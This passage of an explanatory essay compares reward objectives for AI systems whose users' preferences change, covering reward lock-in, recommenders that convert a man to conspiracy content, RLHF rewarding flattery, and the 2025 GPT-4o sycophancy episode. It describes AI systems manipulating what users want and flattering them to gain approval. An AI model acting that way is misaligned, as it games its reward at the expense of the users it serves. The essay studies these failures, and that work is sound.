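A system could instead use R_θ₀, the person's first reward function, for every step. This *initial reward* is the closest of the eight objectives to a preference snapshot. Developers record what a user wants at the start and train the system to maximise it over long simulated conversations. Since later preferences don't affect the reward, the system seems to have no incentive to change them.

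This works for the man in the example if developers record his preferences before he encounters any conspiracy content. If they record them after his conversion, the best policy is to keep showing him the content forever. If he loses interest on his own, the system will convert him again, because the snapshot still gives the content 100 points. Carroll and colleagues call this *reward lock-in*. They also describe a therapy chatbot trained on the wishes of a user who endorses unhealthy patterns of thought. The chatbot would probably encourage those patterns, even if the user would otherwise have come to question them.

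Maximising the first self's scores can also change the person. In an example adapted from the philosopher Derek Parfit, Derek's greatest ambition is to be a poet, even if it wouldn't make him happy. He isn't acting on this ambition, but an assistant could motivate him to. His first self gives the highest scores to a life of poetry, so the assistant pushes him into it and keeps him there. Derek turns out to dislike the life, and his new reward function scores every step at −10. His preferences change as a side effect of the assistant giving him what he first wanted, since the objective contains no reward for changing them.

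### Eight objectives compared

The table shows what each objective recommends for the man who starts out disliking conspiracy content, and for Derek before he becomes a poet.

| Objective | Whose scores count | Conspiracy content | Encouraging Derek | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time reward | the self at each step | show | no | rewards influence that raises later scores |
| Final reward | the self at the end | show | yes, until the last step | the system can shape its own judge |
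| Initial reward | the first self | don't show | yes | lock-in, or misery later |
| Natural shifts reward | the selves he would have had without the system | don't show | yes | can't aim for better than the natural course |
| Constrained real-time reward | the self at each step, with influence forbidden | don't show | no | may leave little for the system to do |
| Myopic reward | the current self, one step ahead | don't show | yes | allows influence that pays immediately |
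| Privileged reward | one self, chosen in advance | depends on the choice | depends on the choice | somebody has to choose |
| ParetoUD | every possible self, each with a veto | don't show | no | often permits only inaction |

Final reward rests on the idea that people judge best in retrospect. But it favours conversion even with a horizon of one step, because the converted self rates the content at 100, while the unconverted self rates doing nothing at only 10. Carroll and colleagues see a resemblance to RLHF, in which people judge a response after reading it, so training can reward flattery or an authoritative tone that sways their judgement. The resemblance is loose, since the people who rate responses are often not the people who later use the model. If each reply counts as a single step, RLHF looks more like myopic reward.

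Natural shifts reward allows for people maturing on their own. It still fails Derek, who would have kept his ambition if nobody had helped him act on it. Constrained real-time reward protects him by requiring that his preferences develop exactly as they would have without the system, but this would also rule out a tutor who gets a pupil interested in history. Privileged reward works if the designers pick the right self. However, Derek's case shows that even a system serving only one self can move the person away from that self.

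The UD in ParetoUD stands for "unambiguous desirability", which means that every self rates the policy at least as highly as doing nothing. Among the policies that pass, the system picks one that no other dominates. Dominance means the same as in multi-objective optimisation, with a person's possible selves as the objectives. The method works when the selves agree enough. In one example, Taylor is stuck between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. The stuck self, the cook and the teacher all rank staying stuck last, so the system may encourage either career.

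Such agreement becomes rarer as the number of selves grows. If each self were equally likely to rate a policy above or below doing nothing, independently of the others, a policy would pass with probability 1/4 for two selves and about 1/1,000 for ten. The condition also requires approval from every self that the system *could* produce, including selves that would exist only after manipulation. The converted man can therefore block a policy that would never convert him. If he would prefer no content at all to factual news, ParetoUD rules out showing news to the original self, who might enjoy it.

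Carroll and colleagues compare choosing an objective to combining several reward functions into one in multi-objective reinforcement learning. The philosopher Richard Pettigrew similarly proposes taking a weighted average of the different selves' utilities, which leaves open who sets the weights. The comparison is limited because the assistant's actions help determine which selves exist, whereas turning up the heater can't give Ana Ben's preferences.

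Even a good formula would get some cases wrong if it used only the numbers. In one example, an AI personal trainer can nudge Diana to exercise when she is tired and scrolling on her couch. When tired, she scores a nudge at −100 and being left alone at 10. Once energised, she scores a nudge at 100 and being left alone at −100, even for times when she is tired. These scores are the same as in the conspiracy example, so any rule based only on the scores and the dynamics must treat the two cases alike. Yet many people would want the trainer to nudge Diana and the recommender to leave the man alone.

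The model leaves out whether the person's beliefs are true, which might distinguish the two cases. If the conspiracy theories are false, the converted man likes the content partly because he is mistaken. Carroll and colleagues mention the option of scoring every step as the person would if they had correct beliefs, which would give a reason to discount his later scores regardless of which self came first. This wouldn't settle Diana's case, because she may not be mistaken about anything when she is tired.

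### Moving preferences into the state

By the definitions used here, the man's conversion is objective-function drift, since he gives the same content −100 one day and 100 the next. But an engineer could include his cognitive state in the situation and write a single reward function for the pair (s, θ). Only the state would then change, so the drift would be environment drift. HorizonBench's fixed R works the same way, with a changing list of the user's preferences as its input. This reformulation is the reverse of the robotics method that expresses a change of dynamics as a change of reward.

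The fixed function must still assign a score to showing conspiracy content to a man who is already converted. The score could be 100, which his current self would give, or −100, which his original self would give. Choosing 100 amounts to using real-time reward. Either choice gives a fixed function of the same enlarged state, so enlarging the state gives no reason to prefer either.

Carroll and colleagues prove that the conversion works for any objective that gives a score to each complete history, which covers real-time, initial and final reward. The state records everything that has happened so far, and the reward is zero at every step except the last, when it equals the whole score. This ordinary MDP has the same best policies as the original problem. But the designers have to choose the score before the conversion.

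An engineer can choose real-time reward without noticing, by adding the user's mood to the state and continuing to use current ratings as the reward. A standard learning algorithm will then treat the user's preferences like any other part of the environment that its actions can alter. Solving again with the old objective was safe after the landlord's cap, but here, with a horizon of three steps, it produces the policy that converts the man.

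It doesn't help either to fix the outcome and ask whether anyone values it differently. Even if the outcome is "this man is a contented conspiracy theorist", his earlier self gives it a low score and his later self gives it a high one.

### When new feedback confirms the change

Fresh feedback may not expose the mistake. Suppose a recommender spends a month converting the man, and its developers then ask him to compare showing the content with doing nothing. He now scores showing it 200 points higher than doing nothing, so he picks it every time. A new reward function based on his answers gives the content a high score, and the retrained system keeps showing it.

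Discounting old data, as NS-DPO does, makes this worse, because the earlier comparisons are the only evidence that the man once objected. The system would also do well on the usual measures. He is satisfied, the reward function predicts his choices, and regret measured by his current preferences is close to zero. The system matches his preferences closely because it has moved them towards what it was already doing.

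Repeated retraining can also cause a recommender to influence its users. In 2016, YouTube trained its recommender to pick the video with the highest predicted watch time for the whole session. Such a recommender doesn't plan ahead, but session length also depends on its later recommendations. Each time developers retrain it on the data it has generated, its predictions reflect its own improved later choices. Carroll and colleagues show that under mild assumptions this process arrives at the same policy as long-horizon reinforcement learning, so a system that looks myopic can acquire the incentives of one that plans. They add that real recommenders also filter and reorder their suggestions, and that researchers have yet to study how much this limits the recommenders' influence.

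To detect influence, developers need to compare what people want with what they would have wanted otherwise, and a survey of current users doesn't provide that comparison. Carroll and colleagues define influence as any difference between how a person's reward function develops with the system and how it would develop if the system did nothing. Researchers studying social media have represented "doing nothing" in several ways, including feeds in reverse chronological order, random recommendations and no platform, and they disagree about which is best.

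### Ratings after people have acted

People may also judge an answer differently later because they have learned more about it. In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time*, Gebreegziabher, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied this with a browser extension called BITE, which eight people used for two weeks. When a participant talked to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini about one of nine topics, such as travel or homework, a pop-up requested ratings on a five-point scale. If the participant later opened an email that seemed related, a second pop-up showed the old conversation and requested new ratings. The extension recorded 182 conversations, 69% of them about homework. Participants rated 71 conversations twice, on average 44 hours apart.

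| Rating | Increased | Decreased | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance | 18 | 36 | −0.32 |
| Trust | 8 | 32 | −0.38 |
| Accuracy | 3 | 20 | −0.28 |
| Clarity | 0 | 29 | −0.75 |
| Harmfulness | 15 | 0 | +0.21 |

All five average ratings got worse. Only the fall in trust was statistically significant (p = 0.045), and it would not be after correcting for testing five ratings. The reported p-value for clarity (0.068) is oddly high, because 29 decreases and no increases should give a much smaller one. Gebreegziabher and colleagues probably compared one average per participant, which leaves very little data. The study also had no group that rated conversations again without a related email. If the first ratings were near the top of the scale, random variation alone would have made the second ratings lower.

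The interviews give a better idea of why people revised their views. One participant confidently told colleagues about a workplace policy that ChatGPT had described, then learned from one of them that it no longer applied. Another followed a recipe from a conversation outside the rated set, but needed YouTube to make sense of it and got less food than she expected. Both seem to have wanted correct policies and clear recipes all along, and later found out that the answers fell short. This is new information rather than a change in values, as with the smokers who learned about heart disease.

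The participant with the recipe came closest to a change in values. The repeated surveys made her more aware of how often the model affirmed what she said, and she became more critical of supportive answers. But she may only have learned that the model's praise meant little. Gebreegziabher and colleagues acknowledge that they can't separate better judgement from changed expectations or hindsight bias, and that the prompts themselves may have made people more critical.

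If most revisions come from new information, later ratings are a better guide to the same preferences, which supports using final reward. But the information in these cases came from a colleague, a kitchen and other websites, whereas in the conspiracy example the system supplies the material that changes the man's judgement. Waiting improves a rating if the person has been able to check the answer against something else, but may make it worse if the assistant has been their main source in the meantime.

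### The April 2025 update to GPT-4o

OpenAI had a public failure with immediate ratings. On 25 April 2025 it finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT, and three days later it began withdrawing the update because the model had become sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

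OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, and their relative weights shape the result. The update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Sycophancy could increase without anyone's preferences changing, because the company had reweighted its own objectives in favour of immediate approval, and users sometimes approve more of answers that agree with them.

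The checks before release didn't stop the update. Automated evaluations generally looked good, and the few users who tried the new version seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well. The user trials relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, the same kind of rating used in training, so they could easily miss a problem that those ratings had caused. OpenAI has since promised to test for sycophancy and to block launches over behaviour problems even when user trials go well.

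OpenAI said in its first statement about the withdrawal, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give heavy weight to long-term satisfaction. This should help if people tire of flattery, as they do of clickbait. But the controller also achieves long-term satisfaction when it chills Ben until he likes it. Measuring satisfaction over a longer period reduces the reward for tricks that wear off, but it can also encourage an assistant to change its user in lasting ways.

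OpenAI's explanation is its own early assessment and includes no experiment that isolates the effect of the thumbs-up signal. The update was live for only a few days, and the company gives no evidence that the update changed what anyone wanted. The episode is therefore better evidence that immediate ratings can mislead developers than that a chatbot can change what its users want.

*Who's in Charge?* (2026) found a similar problem with user ratings on Anthropic's Claude.ai. It looked for conversations that could disempower users in ways they would regret, which were a relatively small share of the total. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment more often than to conversations in general. The paper suggests that short-term preferences may be a poor training signal, but also that people may have a robust desire to defer to an assistant. If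 they do, users might give the same answer when asked again a week later.

### Influence that people want

A ban on all influence would exclude some of the most useful assistants. Carroll and colleagues note that beneficial influence may be the main purpose of a teaching assistant or a therapy chatbot. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) argues that influence is also unavoidable, because people form their preferences partly by using tools, talking to others and answering questions. For example, people like a medical treatment more when they hear its survival rate than when they hear the matching death rate. An assistant has to describe the treatment somehow, so it has no neutral option. This is a problem for objectives that compare a system with doing nothing.

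Kanwal and Tran also point out that societies shape preferences on purpose. Moral education aims to make children fairer and more tolerant, and public health campaigns try to make people want to smoke less. Few people think these efforts are wrong merely because they change what someone wants.

Teaching can pass even the strict test in ParetoUD. Suppose a pupil wants to speak French but dislikes grammar drills. She gives −1 to each of ten weeks of drills and 5 to each of the next ten weeks, when she can speak the language, for a total of 40. Once fluent, she would score the same twenty weeks even higher. Both before and after the course, she would give zero to having no lessons, so she would prefer the course each time, although it changes her tastes. A system that maximises real-time reward over a horizon of ten weeks or less would cancel the lessons, because it would count only the drills.

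The requirement that both selves approve resembles Pettigrew's rule for *nudges*, which are attempts to steer people's choices. Paul and Sunstein had proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person judges herself better off afterwards. Pettigrew objected that the nudge may have produced that judgement, and required her approval both before and after. The pupil approves at both times, but the man in the conspiracy example doesn't, and neither does Diana, whose tired self wants to be left alone.

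But Diana may have signed up for the trainer because she knew she would feel like that. A DR-MDP can't directly represent a wish to be changed, because its reward functions score actions and situations, not changes from one self to another. Carroll and colleagues suggest extending the model to include such wishes. The extended model would distinguish Diana, who asked for a trainer, from the man, who never asked to be converted.

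How a system influences people matters too. A teacher can give reasons that a pupil can check and reject, while a recommender that fills a man's feed with one point of view gives him less to check it against. Kanwal and Tran want changes in preferences to be well grounded in evidence, free of manipulation, and endorsed by the person on reflection. The last condition needs to specify a time, because the person may endorse a change at one time and reject it at another.

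Prior consent has the same difficulty. In the opening example of Carroll and colleagues' paper, Alice has health problems and tells her assistant to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to disregard that instruction and help her order fast food.
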